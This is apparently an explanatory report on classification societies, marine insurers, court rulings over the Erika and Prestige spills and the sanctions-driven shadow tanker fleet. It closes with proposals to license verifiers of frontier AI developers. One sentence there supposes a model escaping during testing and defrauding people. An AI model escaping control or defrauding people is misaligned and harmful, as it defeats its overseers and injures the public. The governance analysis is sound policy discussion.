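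RINA's criminal fine was €175,000, but the damages were much larger. The appeal court awarded the claimants about €200 million. The defendants were jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could demand the full award from any of them. RINA paid €35.8 million, which is about 7 per cent of the roughly €500 million of overall damage but nearly three times what the owner's club paid under the convention. RINA, Total, the club and the 1992 Fund had reached a global settlement in 2011, a year before the final ruling.

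Total lost its protection partly because it had inspected the ship and done it badly. A charterer that never inspects ships could conclude from the ruling that it is safer not to start, though a court might find not inspecting reckless too. A classification society can't avoid inspections, because inspecting ships is its business.

### The owner and the cargo owner

American and English courts have been much more reluctant to make societies pay. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a shipowner sued ABS after its cruise ship hit a rock off British Columbia and sank, arguing that ABS should not have certified the ship. The Second Circuit, the US appeal court for New York, rejected the claim because the owner was itself responsible for having a seaworthy ship and could not treat the certificate as a guarantee. The court also found it hard to believe that ABS, for a fee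 of $85,000, had agreed to insure the ship for the $264 million that the owner wanted.

The court said an injured outsider who had relied on the certificate would be in a different position, so the decision does not settle what a classification society owes to a cargo owner or a coastal state.

In 1995 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided a claim by cargo owners against the classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai. The *Nicholas H* had developed cracks in its hull while carrying metal cargo across the Atlantic. The society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs but accepted temporary ones after the owner objected. The ship sailed on and sank about a week later. The cargo was worth roughly $6 million, but the law limited the shipowner's liability to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest.

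The surveyor gave way to a customer, which is close to what critics of the societies fear most. The Lords assumed for the purpose of the case that he had been careless, but decided by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Under English law, a duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The claim failed on fairness. As De Bruyne describes the reasoning, societies are non-profit bodies that work for the collective welfare, and a duty would have exposed them to claims over every type of survey and added a layer of insurance. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought it was an ordinary case of carelessness that destroyed somebody's property.

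The collective welfare argument is weaker than it looks, because patients can sue a hospital even when it is a non-profit body that serves the public. The insurance argument is stronger, since cargo owners generally have their own cover and a successful claim would mostly have moved money from one insurer to another.

The decision concerned property. But De Bruyne thinks an English court might well find a duty if a lax survey killed or injured people on board, because in *Perrett v. Collins* (1998) the Court of Appeal allowed an injured aircraft passenger to sue the body that had certified the plane. In a Dutch case, the vessel *Linda* capsized because of a corroded bottom a year after a society had certified it for the Dutch government, and damaged another company's dredging equipment. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the company's claim in 2004 because the safety rules existed to protect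 public safety, not the company's financial interests.

### What Spain failed to prove against ABS

*Sundance* had left aside outsiders like Spain, which had no contract with ABS and could not inspect every tanker that passed its coast. But Spain conceded that a classification society should not have to pay for ordinary negligence. It argued only that ABS had been reckless, meaning it had disregarded an obvious and unjustifiably high risk.

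In 2010 the New York trial court ruled against Spain on the law, holding that a classification society owes no duty, even to avoid recklessness, to a coastal state with which it has no specific relationship. In 2012 the Second Circuit assumed, without deciding, that ABS owed Spain a duty, but found too little evidence of recklessness for a jury to consider. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether a society can be liable to a coastal state for recklessness or negligence. It also did not find that ABS had surveyed the *Prestige* well.

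Spain's choice of law made its case harder to prove. It wanted American law to apply because that was likely to be more favourable than the law of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state, so it argued that the wrongful conduct had happened at ABS headquarters in the United States. It then had to prove misconduct by senior managers there, although the surveyors had worked in Guangzhou and Dubai. Spain did not argue on appeal that mistakes in the Dubai survey amounted to a breach by ABS staff in the United States.

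Much of Spain's evidence came from reforms that ABS itself had proposed after the *Erika*, which Spain treated as a sign that ABS knew the existing rules were dangerous. Livingston wanted evidence beyond the proposals and the press release announcing them, and thought that adopting a reform, even late, weakened the case for recklessness. If she had accepted Spain's argument, lawyers for classification societies would have had good reason to advise against proposing stricter rules.

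But her reasoning also protects societies when standards are low across the whole industry. No society required fatigue analysis for existing ships in February 2000, and she held that this counted strongly against Spain, although custom alone could not decide the matter. If every society avoids stricter requirements for fear of losing customers, a claimant will find it hard to show that any one of them was reckless.

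### Societies that claim a state's immunity

A society can also argue that a court has no power to hear the case. Under international law, a state generally cannot be sued in another state's courts for its public acts, though it can be sued for commercial ones. Societies issue statutory certificates on behalf of flag states, so they have claimed the same immunity.

RINA claimed state immunity when survivors and relatives sued it in Genoa over the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, which sank in the Red Sea in 2006 with the loss of more than 1,000 lives. RINA had classed the ferry and certified it for Panama, its flag state. The Genoa court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could hear the case. In *LG v. Rina* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled that immunity protects a society only if it was exercising public powers, and that working for a flag state is not enough. A society that is paid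 to check a ship against rules it did not make is doing technical work, and the flag state keeps the final say. The Court of Justice left the Genoa court to confirm that this described RINA's role, and it did not decide whether RINA had been careless.

ABS made a similar claim to immunity when France sued it in Bordeaux over the *Prestige*. The French Court of Cassation rejected the claim in 2019. According to the CMI Database, the court held that a society can claim the flag state's immunity for statutory certification but not for classification. France's complaint was about classification, the surveys ABS was contracted to do for the shipowner. The court allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether ABS was at fault.

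The French distinction is hard to apply when one surveyor does both jobs in the same visit. If the surveyor from Tokyo looks at a corroded frame once and approves it for both certificates, a claimant can base the claim on the class survey alone. The immunity would then make little practical difference, unless a society had done only statutory work on the ship.

### What a flag state can recover

Directive 2009/15, the EU law on how member states work with classification societies, requires each state's agreement with a society to include liability terms. These terms apply when a court or an arbitration settlement has made the state pay for an accident that the society caused.

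| What the society did | What the state can recover from it |
|---|---|
| Wilful act or gross negligence | The full amount, in proportion to the society's part in the loss |
| Negligence or recklessness causing death or injury | The same, but the state may agree to a cap of €4 million or more |
| Negligence or recklessness damaging property | The same, but the state may agree to a cap of €2 million or more |

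The directive does not give victims a claim against the society. These terms apply only if someone successfully sues the flag state, which can often rely on immunity in foreign courts. The minimum caps are also tiny compared with the cost of a large spill. A €2 million cap is 0.4 per cent of the *Erika*'s €500 million.

De Bruyne criticises the directive for not defining "reckless" or "gross negligence". The difference matters because a society may pay €2 million for a reckless survey and the full loss for a grossly negligent one. Under the 1992 convention, by contrast, recklessness removes a defendant's protection, provided the defendant also knew damage was probable.

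### A club that pays only after its member

Spain also pursued the *Prestige*'s insurer, the London P&I Club (formally the London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association). The club had put up about €22.8 million, the limit of the owner's liability under the convention. Its policy covered oil pollution up to $1 billion, and Spain sought the remainder.

The club relied on its "pay to be paid" rule against claims beyond the convention limit. Under this rule, it reimburses an owner only after the owner has paid the victims. The rationale is that a mutual agrees to reimburse its members, and sets its price on the assumption that it will not face direct claims from every victim in every country. The House of Lords upheld such rules in 1990 in *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*. English legislation of 2010 overrides them for claims over death and injury but not for claims over polluted beaches.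 The rule is harsh in practice because it protects the club most fully when the owner is insolvent, which is when victims most need the insurance.

Spain and the club then won in different courts. In 2013 a London arbitrator decided that Spain and France had to bring their claims in arbitration, as the policy required, and that the club owed them nothing until the owner paid. The two states were already suing in Spain. Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018) reports that the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the master and the club to pay more than €1.5 billion to Spain, France and 269 other claimants. The policy limited the club's share to $1 billion, and in March 2019 a Spanish court authorised enforcement of about €855 million against the club.

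Spain needed an English court to register this judgment before it could collect the money there. The EU's Court of Justice sided with Spain in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022). English courts still had to follow EU rules because the case had begun before Brexit, yet they refused registration. In *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal explained that the 2013 award already bound Spain, so enforcing a contradictory judgment would be against English public policy. Spain tried to appeal again, but in May 2025 the UK Supreme Court said it had no jurisdiction to hear a second appeal, according to its page on *The Kingdom of Spain v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance* (2025).

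By then the club was claiming money from Spain and France. Two more arbitrators had decided in 2023 that the states owed it compensation for suing in court instead of going to arbitration. The Court of Appeal cancelled those awards in 2024. It reasoned that the normal remedy is an order to stop the lawsuit, that English law does not allow such an order against a foreign state, and that arbitrators could not award compensation in its place.

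On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the club's appeal in *The Kingdom of Spain and another v The London Steam-Ship Owners'* (2026). González reports in *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* (2026) that the judgment opens with the principle that an outsider cannot take a contract's benefits without its burdens. The court did not fix the amount, according to El Español's *El Supremo de Reino Unido reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora* (2026).

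The final sum may depend on what Spain does next. González reports in *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige* (2026) that at the June hearing the club wanted protection in case Spain and France pursued it in another country. If Spain seized €855 million of the club's assets abroad, it could have to pay back a similar sum as compensation. If Spain stops, the club's loss may be little more than its legal costs. According to Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments*, the ruling gives London insurers more protection against claimants who ignore arbitration clauses.

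Twenty-four years after the spill, Spain has collected nothing from ABS in New York and nothing in England on its €855 million judgment. Spanish taxpayers and people who made their living from the coast have borne most of the damage that the convention money did not cover.

### Whether liability would make surveyors more careful

The main argument for making societies liable is deterrence. A society that must pay for spills its surveyors could have prevented has a financial reason to prevent them. De Bruyne argues that liability should deter societies more effectively than drivers, who already take care because they fear for their own lives. A society is a professional organisation that can weigh the cost of a longer survey against the risk of a lawsuit.

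The evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from other fields and is mixed. De Bruyne cites a study by Zabinski and Black, who found that preventable harm to patients rose in American hospitals after states capped damages for malpractice. Other studies have found that liability does not always have the effect economists expect. Hospitals also harm patients often enough to learn from the claims, while a classification society may go decades without a major spill from a ship it certified, and its managers could easily come to treat the risk as remote.

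The main objection is that the fees are tiny compared with the losses. Suppose a society earns $50,000 a year from an old tanker, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a defect it should have found causes a $500 million spill. The society can take two precautions: a $10,000 check of suspicious areas and past records, and a $100,000 full extra survey of the tanks. Each lowers the chance of such a spill by 3 in 10,000, which prevents $150,000 of expected damage a year, so both are worth having.

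| Invented figures, $ per tanker per year | No liability | Capped at $2 million | Capped at $40 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the society saves by taking one precaution | 0 | 600 | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| Does the $10,000 check pay for itself? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the $100,000 survey pay for itself? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expected liability that remains | 0 | 2,000 | 28,000 | 200,000 |
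| **Fee that would cover everything** | **50,000** | **52,000** | **88,000** | **360,000** |

A $2 million cap hardly changes the society's behaviour. Unlimited liability makes the society take both precautions, but the fee rises to more than seven times its old level. The society might prefer to stop classing old tankers, especially if it could not buy insurance against a $500 million claim.

Refusing old ships is not necessarily a bad result. If a tanker cannot earn enough to pay for the risk it creates, its owner should scrap it. But the owner may instead move it to a society with few assets, which can keep its fees low because it has little to fear from a $500 million judgment it could never pay. Liability would then burden the large societies most and might send the worst ships to the societies least able to pay for a wrong certificate.

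Under joint liability, a solvent society may have to pay for an insolvent owner's neglect as well as its own, even though the owner has to maintain the ship and knows more about it than a surveyor who comes once a year. Owners could also become less careful if they expected the society's insurer to pay. Limiting each defendant's liability to its share of the blame would reduce this risk, but victims would then lose whatever the insolvent owner owed.

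Liability can also discourage a society from keeping candid records, which the next surveyor and the next society depend on, because those records could be used in a lawsuit. In court, Spain used ABS's watch list, its internal instructions and a surveyor's advice about the ballast tanks as evidence against ABS.

These objections are strong against unlimited liability but much weaker against a cap in the tens of millions of dollars. In the example, a $40 million cap makes the cheap check worthwhile and adds $38,000 to the fee, which the owner of a working tanker could probably afford. RINA paid roughly $40 million after the *Erika* and is still in business.

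Damages capped at that size would not make the expensive survey worthwhile. But some of the failures in the two disasters would have cost little to avoid, such as RINA's late analysis of the *Erika*'s thickness measurements and ABS's unfinished review of its own files. Even a moderate risk of paying damages might have prevented those.

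## Ships that trade without recognised class or club cover

Class and club cover restrain an owner only if a ship cannot trade without them. Since 2022 hundreds of tankers have carried oil for countries under sanctions, often without class from an IACS member or cover from an International Group club. The industry calls these tankers the shadow, dark or grey fleet.

### How sanctions built the fleet

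The shadow fleet first carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil and grew rapidly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, as Broekhuizen explains in *Sanctions Drive Growth of a Parallel Shipping Economy*, written for the shipbroker Poten & Partners. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU imposed a price cap, which allowed their shipowners, insurers and other service companies to help carry Russian crude to other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less.

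Governments enforced the cap through insurance. The International Group dominates the market, and most of its clubs are in countries that enforce the cap. A Russian seller who wanted more than $60 a barrel therefore needed tankers that could trade without cover from those clubs.

Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands* reports that owners have sold old tankers into the shadow trade for far more than their scrap value. According to the investigative outlet Follow the Money, Western owners have made over $6 billion from such sales. Sanctions thus kept many ships at sea that would otherwise have been scrapped.

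### Size, age and share of the oil trade

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary because people define it differently. The clearest definition comes from the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, which counts a tanker as shadow if its registered owner, manager and flag have no links to the G7 and its partners and it has no International Group cover. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker July 2026* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) used this definition and found that 176 of the 325 tankers that carried Russian oil in June 2026 belonged to the shadow fleet.

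Worldwide estimates are larger because they also count ships in Iranian and Venezuelan trade and ships that were idle that month. The Greek newspaper Naftemporiki has published such figures, and S&P Global reported an estimate by the shipbroker Bancosta in January 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilgenstock and colleagues, June 2026 | Tankers carrying Russian oil with no G7 links and no International Group cover | 176 | 94% over 15 years |
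| Broekhuizen, August 2026 | Tankers worldwide outside Western regulators' reach | 1,000–1,500; up to 20% of some size classes | Not given |
| Freight News, October 2025 | "Grey fleet" tankers able to carry over 34,000 tonnes | 977, or 17.3% of that size range | 20.2 years on average for the grey fleet |
| Naftemporiki, December 2025 data | Tankers outside Western insurance and certification | 520, or 12.5% of tanker tonnage | 19.5 years on average for the whole shadow fleet |
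| Bancosta, in S&P Global | "Shadow fleet", not defined further | 15% of the tanker fleet | Not given |

KSE's definition does not mention class. The number of tankers without recognised class is therefore less certain than the number without club cover.

Shadow tankers carried 70 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude in May 2026 but only 27 per cent of its refined products, according to Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues' *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker June 2026*. Their share of crude and products together was about 54 per cent in June, based on figures in the July edition. Broekhuizen's estimate for all Russian seaborne oil is well above that, at 65 to 70 per cent, and much closer to the tracker's figure for crude alone.

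### Leaving the system step by step

Suppose the imaginary tanker's owner sells it to a new company in the Seychelles, which wants to carry Russian crude to India at a price above the cap. The Norwegian club and the London hull insurer must stop covering the tanker, and the society in Tokyo is likely to withdraw class too. If a government then puts the tanker on a sanctions list, the ship loses access to insurance and maintenance in much of the world, according to Lin's *Governments should address shadow fleet's safety issues in sanction rules*.

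The new owner next needs a flag. Ships flying the Russian or Cameroonian flag carried 53 per cent of the Russian oil that the shadow fleet moved in June 2026. If every real registry refuses, the owner can buy papers from a fraudulent one, which issues them in a country's name without that country's authority. More than 300 shadow tankers moved to fraudulent flags during 2025, according to the newsletter Maritime Data.

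A society outside IACS can then class the tanker. Its surveyors may be competent, but IACS's transfer procedure does not cover the move, so they may never receive the record of the tanker's steel held in Tokyo.

IACS, the main association of classification societies, withdrew the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's membership in March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It did so because of the war, not because it had found the register's surveys to be bad. But shipowners who used the register lost the class that clubs such as Gard require, whether or not their ships were sound.

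The tanker also needs an insurer. In June 2026, 48 of the 176 shadow tankers in KSE's data had Russian insurance, mostly from Balance, AlfaStrakhovanie and Sogaz. The other 128 had neither a known Russian insurer nor a club in the Group. A tanker's new insurer can confirm the cover to the flag state with a blue card. The tanker then has all the usual documents, but there may be nobody able to pay for a spill.

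The last step is finding a port and a buyer that accept the papers. Industry participants told S&P Global in October 2025 that Chinese and Indian buyers were generally willing to receive ships under EU and UK sanctions.

### A certificate with no insurer behind it

Some ships carry false insurance papers. In 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the Danish outlet Danwatch reported that dozens of ships, many in the shadow fleet, had used certificates from Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway that had no licence to sell insurance. Norway's good reputation in marine insurance probably made the certificates more convincing. An official who only asked to see a certificate would have accepted it, but checking Norway's list of licensed insurers would have shown that Ro Marine was not on it.

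It is much harder to say how common forgery is. PISM's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (2026), from a Polish foreign policy institute, refers to more than 700 tankers without reliable insurance. India Seatrade News cites S&P data in which more than 800 of over 1,000 sanctioned ships had no confirmed insurance. Neither figure is a count of forgeries, because some of these ships may have real insurers that are secretive or too small to pay for a large spill.

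### The *Caroline Bezengi*

The tanker *Caroline Bezengi*, built in 2001, left the Russian port of Novorossiysk in April 2026 with crude for India. On 8 June its crew reported an apparent explosion off Yemen, and on 30 June it ran aground off Oman with an estimated 800,000 barrels on board. By 12 August an oil spill specialist put the slick at more than 2,000 square kilometres, five times the figure Oman had given two days earlier, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026).

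*A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026) describes a wreck that no recognised Western insurer covered. Cameroon had struck the tanker and 38 other ships from its register in June. The registered owner, apparently based in China, did not answer Oman's orders to remove the wreck, and no insurer came forward to fund the clean-up. The international compensation funds also declined to pay, because they were treating the explosion as an act of war. Oman was left to pay most of the cost.

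That last point weakens the case as evidence about insurance. The liability convention frees an owner from paying for damage caused by an act of war, and clubs normally leave war risks to separate insurers, so even a tanker with Group cover might have had no ordinary club cover for this spill. Its owner would probably have had a war-risk policy, though, and Oman would have had someone to negotiate with. The case is also poor evidence about maintenance, since investigators suspect a limpet mine. By late October the leak had apparently stopped, but the wreck was still on the rocks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Caroline Bezengi Oil Leaks Off Oman Have Been Halted*.

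The fleet has not yet caused the wave of disasters that many people feared. The Maritime Executive's *2025 Claims Data Shows That Shipping Has Come a Long Way* (2026) cites figures from the insurer Allianz showing that total losses of ships have fallen steadily since 2016, when there were 127. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that a tanker's age has little influence on accidents, at least below thirty years, because spills have been rare while many old ships were trading. The rarity of spills doesn't show this, because a low total can hide a large difference between old and new ships, such as the one in the European Commission's count of tankers lost in the 1990s.

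There are also signs that some of these ships are unsafe. The shadow tanker *Pablo* exploded off Malaysia in 2023, and a former crew member of another old tanker told NRK that lines burst under pressure and generator trouble caused daily breakdowns. One sailor's account is weak evidence about a thousand ships, but few independent inspectors have access to the rest.

### Insurance checks, boardings and new flags

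Governments began by putting ships on sanctions lists, and by October 2025 the EU and five countries, including the United States, had listed 610 Russian oil tankers (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025, *Russian Oil Tracker*). Listing hindered these ships but did not stop most of them. Of the 596 tankers that the EU had listed by June 2026, 431 loaded in Russia at least once after being listed. They carried 1.03 billion barrels, or 26 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports since August 2024.

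Sanctions on insurers have had mixed results. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned two large Russian marine insurers, Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie. In June 2026 AlfaStrakhovanie still covered 15 of the shadow tankers in KSE's data. Ingosstrakh covered none, but Balance covered 20. If owners are replacing a large insurer with smaller ones, the sanctions may have made coastal states less likely to be paid.

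Coastal states in the Baltic and North Sea also ask passing tankers for proof of insurance, as PISM describes. This can expose a ship with no papers, but it is less useful against a forged certificate unless officials contact the insurer. Even if a Russian insurer confirms the cover, that does not show the insurer could pay for a large spill in Denmark.

Action against flags has probably changed owners' behaviour the most. Under pressure from Western governments, Gabon, the Cook Islands, Barbados, the Comoros and Gambia removed tankers from their registers. This left many of the tankers effectively stateless, and the law of the sea allows a warship to board a stateless ship. PISM counts over a dozen tankers detained in EU waters in 2025 and 2026. The United States seized others, including the *Davina*. Sharma's *Safety Oversight Must Not be Pushed Out of Sight* gives the *Davina* as an example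 of a ship that was both falsely flagged and out of class.

The research group CREA found that Europe's detentions were working, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. Yet in December 2026 the International Maritime Organization's database still listed 587 ships as falsely flagged. Many owners have responded to the detentions by registering their ships in Russia. The Russian flag's share of shadow tankers fell from 43.2 per cent in the spring of 2022 to between 12 and 14 per cent by 2024, then rose to 23.7 per cent in early 2026, according to KSE Institute (2026).

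RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* explains that Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from the shadow fleet, but turned to its own register when other flags became unavailable or too risky. Some shadow ships now pass through the English Channel with military escorts. The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* describes plans to expand the register further. Russian registration is a setback for anyone who wants to board the tankers, but it may be slightly safer than a false flag because a real state is legally responsible for each ship.

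Enforcement has also made some old tankers less profitable. *Focus on tanker fleet* (Ifchor Galbraiths, 2026) reports that every very large or Suezmax tanker that left the fleet in the first part of 2026 was under sanctions, and that they left partly because some had trouble finding work. But governments do not seem to expect the shadow fleet to disappear. *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the Consultative Shipping Group, a forum of maritime nations, used its first statement in 60 years to describe uninsured shadow fleets as a permanent feature.

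### Leaving because of sanctions and leaving to save money

Once a tanker carries Russian crude above the price cap, its club must drop it, even if the hull is perfect. Most of these owners did not leave because they found surveys too strict. In an invented example, a tanker earns $12 million a year in ordinary trade, and its owner could save $1.2 million a year on repairs, surveys and premiums by giving up recognised class and club cover.

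| $ million a year | Carries oil under sanctions | Carries ordinary cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on repairs, surveys and premiums | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Change in earnings | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| **Gain or loss from leaving** | **+4.2** | **−1.8** |

The first owner earns 25 per cent more because sellers under sanctions pay extra for a willing ship, and would leave class even if doing so saved nothing on safety. The second earns 25 per cent less because most charterers refuse the ship, so that owner is better off staying in class. The growth of the shadow fleet is therefore strong evidence that owners can leave, but much weaker evidence that they would leave just to avoid safety costs.

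KSE's data support this distinction. In April 2022, before the price cap, shadow tankers carried only about 10 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil, although lenient flags and societies outside IACS were already available. In September 2025, tankers with International Group cover carried 26 per cent of Russia's crude but 81 per cent of its refined products. Refined products had separate price caps, which probably left more of that trade lawful for mainstream ships. If most owners had been trying to avoid surveys, many more product tankers would probably have left too.

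The two motives can still reinforce each other. An owner facing an expensive special survey has more reason to sell into the shadow trade, and an owner who only wants to avoid repairs can use the same flags, societies and insurers that serve that trade.

### Why the buyer matters most

Clubs and leading societies could refuse these tankers but could not stop them from trading, because ports and cargo buyers elsewhere accepted other documents. Ships need class and club cover to trade only where ports or cargo owners require them.

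Buyers refuse a ship when they would lose more by accepting it. They take US sanctions more seriously than European ones because so much trade depends on the dollar. The grace period for US sanctions on the Russian oil producers Rosneft and Lukoil ended in November 2025. In the last week of that month, the two companies' seaborne exports fell to 1 million barrels a day, from an average of 1.9 million that year, according to S&P Global. One week's figures may exaggerate the effect, but they suggest that pressure on buyers can work quickly.

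That pressure depends on governments' other needs. After the war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the US government temporarily waived some of its sanctions on Russia to hold down oil prices, and Russian shipments rose.

High demand for tankers has also led US officials to consider letting ships from the shadow fleet return to ordinary trade. The tanker owners' association Intertanko wants proof of transparent ownership, new inspections, recognised class and club cover before these ships return, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*. The United States sold the first tankers it had seized only on condition that the buyers scrap them.

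## Current proposals to certify and insure AI developers

A shipowner needs a class certificate to get ordinary insurance, but the companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier developers, face no such condition. Several American laws and proposals would have independent verification organisations, or verifiers, examine these companies, but none of the laws and bills below makes a frontier developer's insurance depend on passing an examination. Insurers have separately begun to sell AI cover, and one requires a safety certificate first.

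### Private verifiers that compete for developers

Most of the bills draw on the idea of a "regulatory market," which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that the government would set the outcome it wants. It might require, for example, that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. The government would then license several private companies to work out the tests and rules that achieve this outcome. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these companies and stay in good standing with it, or face penalties.

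The developer could choose its verifier and switch later. Hadfield wants verifiers to compete because good methods for testing AI hardly exist yet, and a profitable market would attract the money and people to invent them. Hadfield accepts that verifiers would also compete by being less burdensome. As a safeguard, the government could withdraw a verifier's licence, which would end its whole business, and having several verifiers makes that threat credible. The model's integrity therefore "rests entirely" on how well the government regulates the verifiers.

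A government can judge verifiers more easily when it can count the results of their work. It can compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but a verifier that is careless about biological weapons may have a perfect record until the first attack.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer that meets a verifier's standards and passes a yearly audit would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the telephone company. The developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, or if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents below $500 million.

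To stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, a government commission could revoke a negligent verifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $200 million. The lenient verifier would still be cheaper on average if the chance of revocation were below 5 per cent a year. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct, so the chance could easily be that low.

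### State laws and bills

California's SB 813 would have given similar protection to developers who met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026).

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a broad consumer protection law, includes a pilot programme for verifiers. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five of them, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). A think tank report, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), describes the pilot most fully. The pilot is voluntary and begins on 1 July 2027. The state sets the outcomes, and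 the verifiers write the technical criteria. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it, though this does not shield it completely. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

Under an Ohio bill, HB 628, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. A claimant could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier, or hidden serious risks from it. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

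Illinois, by contrast, passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But CSIS points out that Illinois does not license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach legal consequences to their findings. A developer could therefore look for a lenient auditor and risk little more than its reputation.

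### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. A bipartisan group in the House introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to House committees on 23 July as the latest action, so it is far from becoming law.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

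| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit by a third party |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus assessments by a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The licensed verifier also judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. A draft published in June would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to use a licensed verifier, so the July bill probably requires fewer companies to use one.

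A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. To pass, a developer must reduce such risks until a model's expected benefits outweigh them. Verifiers could reasonably disagree about whether a model meets this standard, because both the benefits and the risks are very hard to estimate. A developer might then prefer the verifier with the highest estimate of the benefits.

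An under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers after finding them independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing, even when the developer would prefer they didn't.

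BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new audit duties on AI developers. If it passed, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Who chooses, who pays and what a pass earns

Under all these arrangements, the developer would normally choose and pay the examiner. The arrangements differ more in what the developer gains by passing and in who controls the examiner's licence.

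| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What a pass earns | Who controls the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Academic proposal | Good standing with the government | The government |
| Ball's private governance | Academic proposal | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A government commission |
| California SB 813 | Failed | A shield from civil liability | Attorney general |
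| Connecticut pilot | Law; begins July 2027 | Evidence to use in court | Consumer protection department |
| Ohio HB 628 | In committee when last reported | A presumption of reasonable care | Attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees | Compliance with a federal duty | Under secretary of commerce |
| Illinois audits | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Compliance with a state duty | Nobody, as auditors need no licence |

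Supporters expect insurers to use the results, though the bills do not require it. Hadfield and Freedman suggest in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers could charge verified developers less. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supported SB 813.

### The dispute over developers hiring their verifiers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that these arrangements repeat the mistake made with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies competed by being lenient. A verifier that wants repeat business from a developer has the same incentive to be lenient. Weil adds that if passing also shields a developer from liability, the developer has less reason to reduce any risk that the verifier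 does not test for.

CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, while verifiers would need a public licence. Fathom funded the CSIS report, so this defence is not disinterested. The Connecticut and Ohio texts also bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in, or working for, the developers they examine. These rules are sensible, but they do not address the main problem, which is that a verifier would still lose its fee if a dissatisfied developer left.

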